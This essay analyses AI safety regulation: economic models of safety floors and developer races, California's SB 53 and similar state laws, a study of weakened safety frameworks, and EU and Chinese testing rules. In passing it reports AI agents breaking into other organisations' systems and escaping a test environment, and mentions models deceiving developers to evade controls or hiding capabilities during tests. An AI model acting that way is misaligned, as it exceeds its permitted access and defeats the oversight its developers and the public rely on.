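A strict floor raises the firms' costs, which reduces what they will pay for access. If the floor is high enough, the developer makes a loss and leaves the market, or the firms stop using its model. That may be the right outcome if the product does more harm than good. Tsoy's main measure of welfare cannot show whether it does, because it leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. When an appendix includes that harm, the best level of safety investment usually rises, but it can also fall, because safer models are cheaper to use and firms then produce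 more.

### Whether to regulate developers or users

Lawmakers have to decide whether a safety duty should fall on the developer or on the companies that use its model. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares a rule on downstream companies alone to a food law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no requirements on their suppliers. The suppliers may relax their own checks because they know the restaurants will have to catch any problems.

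The case for regulating users is that they know what the product is for. Laufer gives the example of a company that adapts a general-purpose model to summarise doctors' notes. That company can test the summaries in a clinic, have people review them and watch for errors, whereas the developer cannot foresee every medical use. If the law bound only developers, a company could take a reasonably safe model and sell it for a dangerous purpose.

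The case for regulating developers is that the medical company cannot easily find weaknesses it has inherited from the original model, and that a developer's work benefits all its customers at once. Tsoy's model includes this shared benefit, but in it general safety training is less useful for a particular task than a firm's own. Under one plausible assumption, 10,000 training examples from the developer help each firm as much as 100 of its own. If 50 firms use the developer's model, they could get the same benefit by collecting 5,000 examples between them, so the developer's work is wasteful. If 200 firms use it, they would need 20,000, twice as many as the developer. Developers are therefore better placed to handle problems that recur across many uses, and the firms using their models to handle problems specific to one trade.

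The two models also differ on what happens when only the developer faces a floor. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, the downstream firm keeps adding the same amount, so the whole improvement reaches the product. In Tsoy's model, downstream firms cut their own safety work. If a rule raises the developer's contribution from 40 to 60, a firm with a target of 100 reduces its own from 60 to 40. The developer invests more in safety, but the product is no safer until the developer's contribution alone exceeds the firm's target. Moderate rules can still save money, because the developer does work that many firms would otherwise repeat.

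Both models therefore support putting at least part of the duty on developers. California's law on safety frameworks does this, and the European Union's AI Act places duties on both developers and companies that build applications. If the developer of hiring software would otherwise have done some of the testing, a rule that only makes employers audit the software is more likely to backfire.

The economic models also suggest caution when developers argue that governments should regulate uses of AI instead of AI models, because a developer could favour such a rule simply because it is profitable. In the worked example, a safety floor of 0.60 on the product alone raises the developer's payoff from 0.1875 to 0.30 and leaves the downstream company with nothing.

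### Races between developers

A model of a supply chain with one developer cannot show what happens when a careful developer loses to a faster rival. Tsoy outlines an extension with several developers, but in it competition only lowers access fees, and no developer can win by finishing first. Other models are based on the assumption that finishing first matters most.

The best-known model is in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which determines its chance of avoiding disaster. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and a disaster leaves everyone with nothing.

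Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and losing the race is as bad as a disaster. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its rival could win by choosing any level below 0.2. The rival would do so, since even a small chance of a good outcome is better than losing. To stay ahead, the leader must therefore keep its safety level to about 0.3, the size of its lead, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

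With a safety floor of 0.5 on both teams, the rival can no longer win by dropping below 0.5. The leader no longer needs its lead to guard against that, so it raises its own safety to about 0.8, well above the floor, and still finishes first. The chance of disaster falls to 20%.

If the floor binds only the leader, however, the chance of disaster rises to about 80%, because the leader must choose a safety level of at least 0.5 and the unregulated rival wins with one just under 0.2. A common floor helps only if it covers every developer with a realistic chance of winning, which is hard for a state or national law to do when some competitors are abroad.

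Safety also depends on how much more the winner receives than the loser. If the loser received half of the winner's prize whenever disaster was avoided, the leader in the example could maintain a safety level of 0.6 without a floor, because its rival would have less reason to take risks.

Whether fear of an accident restrains a developer depends on who the accident would harm. In *To regulate or not* (2019), careful developers pay for precautions and advance more slowly, but the risk falls only on developers that skip precautions, which gives those developers some reason to slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a catastrophe that would harm everyone. In its model, developers do not hold back, however large the possible catastrophe. If a rival is about to release an unsafe system anyway, a developer that waits will suffer the same catastrophe and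 also lose the race.

On this reasoning, a rule that delayed every developer could slow the race because none would fall behind by waiting, whereas convincing them all that the danger is enormous would not slow it.

The events of 2026 do not fit the most pessimistic version of this argument. OpenAI held back a model, and Anthropic postponed a training run without waiting for its rivals to do the same. But Anthropic's delay lasted only weeks, and a leader that was only as cautious as its lead allowed would behave in much the same way.

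### What the models leave out

None of these models is estimated from data. Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East that the supply-chain model does not measure the effect of any existing law or show which legal instrument to use. The models can show that a rule might have an unexpected effect, but not how large it would be. Other economists have modelled damages, taxes and pre-release trials instead of floors, and those instruments can create different incentives.

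The supply-chain models also assume that companies only add safety. In practice, as Laufer and colleagues acknowledge, a downstream company that trains an AI model further can weaken the developer's safeguards. A safety floor for developers cannot prevent this, which strengthens the case for placing some duty on users.

The models also leave out research. Each takes the cost of safety as given, whereas much interpretability research aims to find methods that nobody has yet. A costly safety floor might encourage developers to look for cheaper ways to meet it, but it gives them no reason to study dangers that the required tests do not cover, and it could draw staff away from such work.

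The most serious omission is that safety is hard to measure. In the supply-chain models, safety is a number that a regulator can check exactly, and Tsoy explicitly assumes perfect enforcement. A real regulator would have to rely on test results, which developers can improve without making their AI models safer to the same degree.

In the worked example, safety was 0.50 with a floor of 0.40 on the product and 0.25 on the developer. Suppose the developer finds a way to score 0.25 on the official test when its model's true safety is only 0.10, while the regulator can still measure the finished product correctly. The downstream company then has to add 0.30 to reach its floor. The developer earns 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19, slightly more than the 0.1875 it would earn by doing the work properly, so it takes the shortcut. The product's safety falls back to 0.40, the same level as when the law set no floor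 for the developer.

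## Laws that make developers publish their safety plans and test results

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) lets developers write their own safety rules but requires them to publish and follow those rules. This let the state avoid deciding how safe a model must be and how to measure that, which a regulator has to do to enforce a minimum safety standard. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed laws modelled on it.

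### What California requires

SB 53 covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, according to the text in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of the duties apply only to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

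A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten topics, including the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model is dangerous, its use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased models from theft, and the risks of using its own models in-house. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

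SB 53 only requires the framework to cover catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The law therefore doesn't cover bias testing, and it doesn't mention interpretability. Any extra work SB 53 prompts in these three areas will mainly be safety testing.

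A developer must publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer need only give basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. A large developer must also summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Leading developers already publish system cards, which describe a model and its test results, and these can serve as the report.

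Large developers also normally send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary every three months of any assessment of the risks from using their models in-house. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers have little guidance on what to include. They propose covering the models' capabilities, how staff use them, safeguards and oversight.

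Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of such an incident is narrow. If an AI agent breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone or causing catastrophic damage, the developer has to report it only if the agent also deceived the developer to get around its controls. The deception must also have materially increased catastrophic risk and happened outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour. The public cannot obtain the reports through records requests. From January 2027 the Office will give the legislature an anonymised summary each year.

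SB 53 also forbids developers from punishing certain employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for such warnings. The protection covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed it to this group. An engineer elsewhere in the company who learned of a skipped test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

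### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act have the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53 and repeat much of its wording. Two law firms' summaries, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), describe the main differences.

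| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for registration; 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Registration by large developers | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |

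New York's wording is slightly more demanding than California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. The law firm Morrison Foerster regards the two requirements as identical, and a court might agree.

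The power New York gives its regulator could matter more. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers, will administer the law, and the department may add reporting or publication requirements. The department could perhaps use this power to make developers publish particular test results without a new statute.

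Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. MultiState reports that New York's bill originally contained a similar requirement, which legislators removed. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to check whether the developer has complied with the law and to examine the developer's internal controls. It doesn't require anyone to retest the model or judge whether the developer's framework is strict enough. Such audits should make developers' promises more believable without giving developers a reason to promise more.

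### The bill that California rejected

All three laws are milder than SB 1047, a California bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and similar harms, whatever their own safety plans promised. The bill would have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and required them to be able to shut their models down and to have an outside audit every year.

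SB 1047 contained a minimum safety standard, but it was vague and courts would have had to interpret it. A developer that followed a weak safety plan exactly could still have violated SB 1047, but would probably comply with SB 53.

In his veto message, Newsom asked for regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. He then set up an expert group whose recommendations shaped SB 53. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill lost some of its provisions on safety and liability after lobbying by the technology industry.

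### How publication could raise investment

Publishing a document costs a large developer almost nothing, so any effect on investment has to come from how people react to it or from the legal duty to keep the commitments in it.

People's reactions could change the developer's decision in the earlier example, where it skipped a test that cost $2 million because the test was worth only $1 million to it. Suppose the developer now has to publish a summary of its tests, and leaving this one out would cost it $1.5 million in lost customers and recruits. The test is now worth $2.5 million to the developer, so it runs it.

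Publication should put the most pressure on developers that lag behind, because readers can see what their rivals do that they don't. The reports should matter most to business customers, who find it hard to judge a model for themselves. But customers need reports they can compare, and California lets each developer choose its own tests and format. Illinois will at least require machine-readable summaries.

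A safety team that wants money for a test described in the company's published framework can also point out that the company promised the test publicly and is now legally bound to run it. Before 2026, managers could refuse and face only some embarrassment.

The fine alone, at most $1 million per violation, is a weak incentive. In the example, skipping the test costs the developer $1 million in expected harm. A $1 million fine that was certain to be imposed would raise that to $2 million, the same as the cost of the test. If the developer had any real chance of escaping the fine, skipping the test would be cheaper. The legal duty probably has more influence through company lawyers, who may insist on compliance even when the company could afford the fine.

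### How publication could lower investment

Requiring developers to keep their promises also gives them a reason to make fewer, and SB 53 does not specify any test, danger threshold or amount of work that a framework must include.

A law that makes developers publish their safety plans and test results could lead them to promise fewer tests and run fewer. Suppose that without the law a developer would promise 20 tests and run 15. With the law, it might promise only the 12 it is certain to run, and run only those. The share of promises it keeps would rise from 75% to 100%, but it would run a fifth fewer tests. A developer might still run tests it no longer promised because it wanted the results. The risk is greatest for expensive tests that do little for the product, since the promise may have been the main reason to run them.

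The ban on materially false or misleading statements also encourages companies to write vague frameworks. A promise to test every model for 200 hours is easier to break than a promise to test "as appropriate". The law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, but a cautious lawyer may still prefer the vaguer wording.

A duty to publish results can also discourage developers from testing for dangers, because a test that reveals one may later become evidence in court. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes a similar problem with laws on disclosing training data. Developers may accept a penalty for not disclosing if disclosure would expose them to larger claims under copyright or privacy law. They probably have less reason to avoid safety tests than to withhold training data, since they could also have to explain in court why they never tested for an obvious danger.

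### How developers have revised their frameworks

The best evidence on whether developers are promising less comes from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026). Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and whatever each company published about its revisions. Seven had issued at least two labelled versions, and Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions at those companies.

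Commitments could range from a firm "we must" to a loose "we may". Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, when it applied, who had to act, how strongly it bound them, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. Zhu did not count rewording that kept the same force.

For each material change, Zhu asked what someone would learn from reading only the company's account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. Under the strict measure, a change counts as silent unless the account makes clear whether the commitment became stronger or weaker. Under the lenient measure, it counts as silent only if the account doesn't even identify the general type of commitment that changed.

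Companies gave accounts of eight of the twelve revisions, and those eight contained 392 material changes. The accounts described 140 of these changes clearly, mentioned 134 only vaguely and omitted 118. The strict rate, which counts both vague mentions and omissions, is 64% (252 of 392), and the lenient rate, which counts only omissions, is 30% (118 of 392). xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of them, so they have no rate.

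Zhu's totals also leave out five revisions for which Anthropic published a marked-up copy showing every edit. Including them would lower both rates.

The direction of the changes is more relevant to investment. Zhu found that, excluding new commitments, 230 of 306 material changes (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to a companion document or a non-binding section. Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

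The 75% figure can give too bleak an impression, because the companies also added 173 commitments. If every addition counts as a strengthening, just under half of all the changes were weakenings. The figure also treats all changes equally, so dropping a number from one threshold counts as much as giving up a promise to pause development.

Several of the weakenings concerned testing:

- Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold partly by AI progress accelerating to about twice its 2020–2024 rate. It removed the figure and the dates and referred to "historical rates" instead, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.
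- OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside research and government access. In the next version it kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and it did not mention the change in its twelve-item changelog.
- xAI weakened a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

Such changes make it easier for the companies to spend less on testing, but comparing documents cannot show whether they did.

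The study relied heavily on language models to classify the commitments. Zhu did the first pass with a version of Claude, which is made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study. Zhu examined 244 of the 710 classifications individually and accepted the rest after a spot check of 45 led to one correction. Zhu then had the model repeat the work three times and reviewed every disagreement, which moved many changes from "silent" to "partially announced".

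Two other Claude models classified a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed closely with Zhu on whether a commitment had changed and in which direction. They agreed less on whether the company had announced the change, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.667 is the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. Almost all these disagreements were about whether an announcement was clear or vague, which affects the strict measure but not the lenient one, so the 30% figure is more reliable than the 64%. No other person classified the commitments independently, so all the figures depend on Zhu's interpretation of Zhu's own rules.

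The study does not show that SB 53 caused the weakening, though the weakening fits the prediction that developers will promise less once the law requires them to keep their promises. Weakenings made up 78% of the traced changes in revisions completed before the law took effect and 72% in later ones. On the strict measure, silence rose from 60% to 67%, but that comparison uses only three revisions from before the law and five from after it. Zhu also had no comparison group of similar developers not covered by the law.

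Competition is another plausible cause. In April 2025, before SB 53's author had added publication duties to the bill, OpenAI said it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable ones. Some developers may also have loosened their frameworks in 2025 because they expected a law, which would make the pre-2026 figures a poor baseline.

Zhu proposes that developers should have to list every material change to their safety frameworks and say whether each one strengthens or weakens a commitment. California requires only a justification, and the European Union's code of practice asks for a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. A company can satisfy either requirement with general remarks. A full list would make customers and employees more likely to notice when a developer promises less, though it would not stop the developer from doing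 so.

### Whether the law moved the laggards

A duty to publish should most affect companies that would otherwise publish nothing. California's legislature stated in SB 53 that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, and justified the law by pointing out that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail.

Few developers, if any, seem to have published their first framework because of a law. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and most of the others in Zhu's study followed around or after a 2024 summit in Seoul, where companies made voluntary safety commitments. Zhu cites a December 2025 assessment that scored twelve developers' frameworks the month before SB 53 took effect.

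California's SB 53 is more likely to affect how soon companies publish test results. In 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available about three weeks before it published a model card, and xAI released Grok 4 more than a month before publishing one. A large developer that did this with a new frontier model today would break the law, unless it had published the required summaries in another form. Both companies published their model cards before SB 53 passed, so in these cases the law would only have made them publish sooner.

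Companies have also written new documents to comply with the law. Anthropic has had a separate Frontier Compliance Framework since December 2025, and OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework alongside its older Preparedness Framework. Separate documents let a company keep the promises it is willing to be sued over apart from those it regards as voluntary. If only the compliance document counts as the legal framework, the company can drop a test from the other one with little legal risk. Zhu found that Anthropic had moved its security-audit commitments into its compliance framework without connecting the two in its account of the revision. Anthropic had also withdrawn the three earlier versions of the compliance framework, so outsiders cannot check its changelog against them.

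xAI, the least open company in Zhu's study, did not visibly change its practice after California's duty to justify material changes took effect. It revised its framework again five months later, in June 2026, and Zhu found no account of that revision either.

New developers that are behind their competitors may be exempt from the most important duties. A start-up that trained a frontier model but had revenue of $400 million would have to publish the model's release date and intended uses, but not a safety framework or test results. This spares small companies the cost of compliance, but a newcomer rushing to catch up may have the strongest reason to skip tests.

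### Evidence from drinking water

Other fields have better measurements of what publication can do. In 1996 the United States Congress required water suppliers to give customers a yearly report on contaminants and any violations of drinking-water standards. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts between 1990 and 2003. Only the larger suppliers had to mail the report to their customers, so the economists could compare how violations changed at suppliers with and without that requirement. The same design would also suit a study of AI laws.

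They estimated that the duty reduced the larger suppliers' violations by 30% to 44%, and the more severe health violations by 40% to 57%. These are large effects for a rule that required no new treatment of the water. Most households cannot change their water supplier, so the pressure on suppliers presumably came more from complaints and local politics than from lost sales.

The result gives only limited support to SB 53. The water reports measured every supplier against government standards, using tests the government required. Suppliers couldn't rewrite those standards to improve their records, as an AI developer can with its own framework. The water reports also gave a simple, direct measure of failure, while a developer's transparency report may run to hundreds of pages.

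In a 2009 paper, Bennear, Jessoe and Olmstead found that even with fixed standards, some Massachusetts water suppliers took more samples than the rules required, which diluted bad results and helped them avoid violations. An official who counted samples might have mistaken the extra ones for greater investment in safety.

### Publication as a source of evidence for later rules

Supporters of SB 53 defend it as a way to collect the evidence that legislators need to write better rules, whether or not it raises safety spending now. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the expert group that Newsom set up, recommended an approach based on "trust but verify". Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, adopted the phrase in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

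Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind these laws in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policies, while waiting may leave society exposed. Developers have much of the technical expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Officials can then check the companies' claims and decide what to require. Several of the report's contributors have since taken jobs at Anthropic, at OpenAI or at the California office that administers the law.

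Research institutes with different political leanings support the argument. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* presents SB 53 as structured transparency that builds a basis for future regulation without freezing the technology. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

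On this view, SB 53 could succeed without increasing safety budgets in 2026, if it led to later rules that did. That depends on whether the evidence is good enough to use. Officials will struggle to compare developers that run different tests and summarise them differently, and SB 53 requires no audit of the summaries. Singer and colleagues say that California still has to decide, among other things, how much detail frameworks should include. They also want the state to strengthen its evaluation capacity and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

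Critics reply that the evidence already justifies stronger rules. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that "mere transparency is insufficient". It notes that several developers had already reported a higher risk of their models helping people make biological threats, and several had found people using their models for cyberattacks. Much of this evidence came from the companies' own disclosures before SB 53 took effect, which shows that disclosure can inform policy, but also that companies would have disclosed some information without a law.

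Stricter rules have followed quickly. Illinois added its audit requirement, and in December 2026 California legislators introduced the ASSURE Act, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, welcomed as bringing SB 53 closer to what it should have been from the start. California's first official summary of incidents is not due until January 2027, so Illinois's legislators acted without it. They copied and extended SB 53 well before it had produced much of the evidence its supporters had in mind.

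## Laws that make developers carry out specified tests

California lets each developer choose its own tests, while the European Union and China restrict that choice. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to run evaluations that reflect "the state of the art", but it does not name any particular test. Chinese regulators judge chatbots against a standard that sets the number of test questions and the share of answers that must be acceptable.

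Requiring a test changes a developer's costs more directly than a duty to publish does. A developer that would otherwise have skipped the test now gains from skipping it only if it expects to avoid a penalty, and rivals under the same law face the same expense. But the requirement increases investment only if officials can tell a thorough test from a cheap one.

### What the European Union requires

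PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* describes guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's executive, under which the AI Act treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 operations to train. Developers must document all such models, but the testing duties cover only those with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm to the public. The Act presumes this risk if training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the Commission can designate smaller models too. The Act sets no minimum revenue for developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington research centre, concludes that the EU covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law.

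Article 55 of the Act contains the main duties. Developers must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show some other way of meeting the same duties. The Code's Safety and Security chapter sets out a process:

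1. The developer writes a safety framework, which defines levels of risk and says which of them it will accept. During development it runs quick tests at points fixed in advance, for example whenever training compute reaches a certain amount.
2. It identifies the risks its model might pose. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; help with cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also has to look for others, such as threats to fundamental rights.
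3. It evaluates the model for each risk and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. It compares the results with the levels in its framework, leaving a safety margin, and does not release the model if the risk is unacceptable.
5. It gives the Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the time of release.
6. It watches for problems after release and updates the report, normally at least every six months for its most capable models.

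The Code requires evaluations to be scientifically rigorous and "at least state-of-the-art", but it names no benchmark or pass mark. Testers must try as hard to draw out a dangerous ability as a realistic attacker would, and must guard against a model that hides what it can do. These requirements can make testing much more expensive. One cheap automated run of Cybench, for example, would not come close to what the Code describes for hacking ability, but having specialists spend weeks giving the model better tools and retraining it to stop refusing would.

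Both the developer's own staff and outside evaluators must test the model, with two exceptions. The developer can skip outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluators. The first exception saves developers from paying for the same test after every small update. Developers could use the second as an excuse, since qualified evaluators are scarce. CSIS points out that the Act itself does not require outside evaluation. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on what makes an evaluator qualified and independent.

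In the Model Report, the developer has to explain how it tested the model, what it found and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. For each relevant evaluation, it must include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and the model's outputs, so that an official can see whether the model failed because the task was hard or because the question was badly written. Summaries of the report become public only where that would help to assess or reduce the risks.

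The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was on that first list. Article 55 still binds companies that did not sign if they offer a model with systemic risk in the EU.

### Enforcement so far

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office can now demand documents, get access to models to run its own evaluations and order corrective measures. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). Detailed rules on those evaluations and on proceedings that may end in a fine took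 effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked developers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies received requests (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). The questions covered security, monitoring after release and how developers allow independent outside testing (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

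OpenAI and Anthropic then came under closer scrutiny because their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission wanted to know, among other things, how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response to the incidents.

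Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that officials were still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had therefore not yet fined either developer for inadequate testing.

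Any case over these incidents will raise the question of whether the Act covers models still in development. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that this exemption covers the incidents. But the Commission told Soares that the duties apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told her that the Act is product legislation built around concepts such as "placing on the market", and that there is no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models.

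The exemption matters more for early checks during training and for models that a company uses only in-house than for tests of released models, because developers have to report those tests to the AI Office anyway. If the lawyers are right, a developer could skip the early and in-house checks without breaking the Act, even though models have already caused damage at that stage.

Legal duties also had limited force before August 2026. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The AI Office could not have fined OpenAI for this at the time.

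### Whether the Act has changed what developers test

There is little public evidence on this. The Model Reports would be the best source, but developers send them to the AI Office rather than publishing them.

Developers already tested voluntarily for some of the risks the Act covers but not for others, which helps indicate where the Act may have added testing. Testing for biological weapons risks was well established. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. Anthropic did this in May and OpenAI in July, before the EU's duties began, so the Act probably added little testing of this kind at either company.

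Tests for manipulation may offer better evidence that the Code affects what developers test. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks. Three months later the Code made harmful manipulation one of the four risks that signatories must assess. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025, and Google reported tests for it when it released Gemini 3 Pro that November. Google had signed the Code, and the timing is consistent with the Code having prompted the tests. But Google DeepMind had been studying manipulation for years and presented the change as a result of that research, so it might have added the tests anyway.

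The AI Office's questions about outside testing could also have had an effect. OpenAI announced its four embedded evaluators about 12 weeks after the office sent its first requests. But the July break-in at Hugging Face gave OpenAI at least as strong a reason to do so.

The Commission is now well placed to track changes in the number of tests, the time allowed for them and the use of outside evaluators by asking the same companies the same questions every year. The first replies come a year too late to show what developers did before the duties began, although officials could ask for older records.

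### Separate duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act also sets testing rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or helps decide who gets into a university. The supplier will have to test such a system before sale against measures and thresholds it has defined in advance. The training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people concerned. The supplier must also examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent or reduce them.

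These rules could do more for bias testing than Article 55, which mostly covers catastrophic risks. Unlike a bias audit law that prescribes the calculation, the Act sets no impact ratio or sample size. A supplier of hiring software can therefore choose its own fairness measure and threshold, within whatever limits regulators and technical standards later set.

The rules were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission had first proposed to make the length of the delay depend on whether technical standards and the arrangements for checking compliance were ready, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office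 Actually Have?*. A broad duty to test was of limited use to companies that did not yet know which tests would be good enough.

The postponement might provide some evidence of the law's effect. If suppliers cut their bias testing after the deadline moved, the approaching law had presumably been causing some of that testing.

### China's fixed test

China's rules for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. A company that offers the public a service that can influence public opinion must assess its safety and register it with the authorities. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had registered. The rules do not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China, a gap similar to the one in the EU's Act.

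A technical document from February 2024, known as TC260-003, turned the general duty into numbers. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it in November 2025 and follows it closely. The standard is formally a recommendation, but a company that wants to register a service has good reason to treat it as compulsory. The main figures in the 2024 document are:

| What the developer checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
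|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by keyword search or software classifier | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |

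The last row prevents an easy form of cheating. Without it, a developer could pass by making its model refuse anything sensitive.

The question bank has to cover 31 risks. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", ranging from subversion of the state to violence and pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex, age or health. Each of these 17 risks needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14, such as breaches of privacy or of business ethics, needs at least 20. The developer must therefore write at least 450 questions on discrimination. These questions test whether the model produces discriminatory statements, not whether it passes over qualified women when it ranks job applications.

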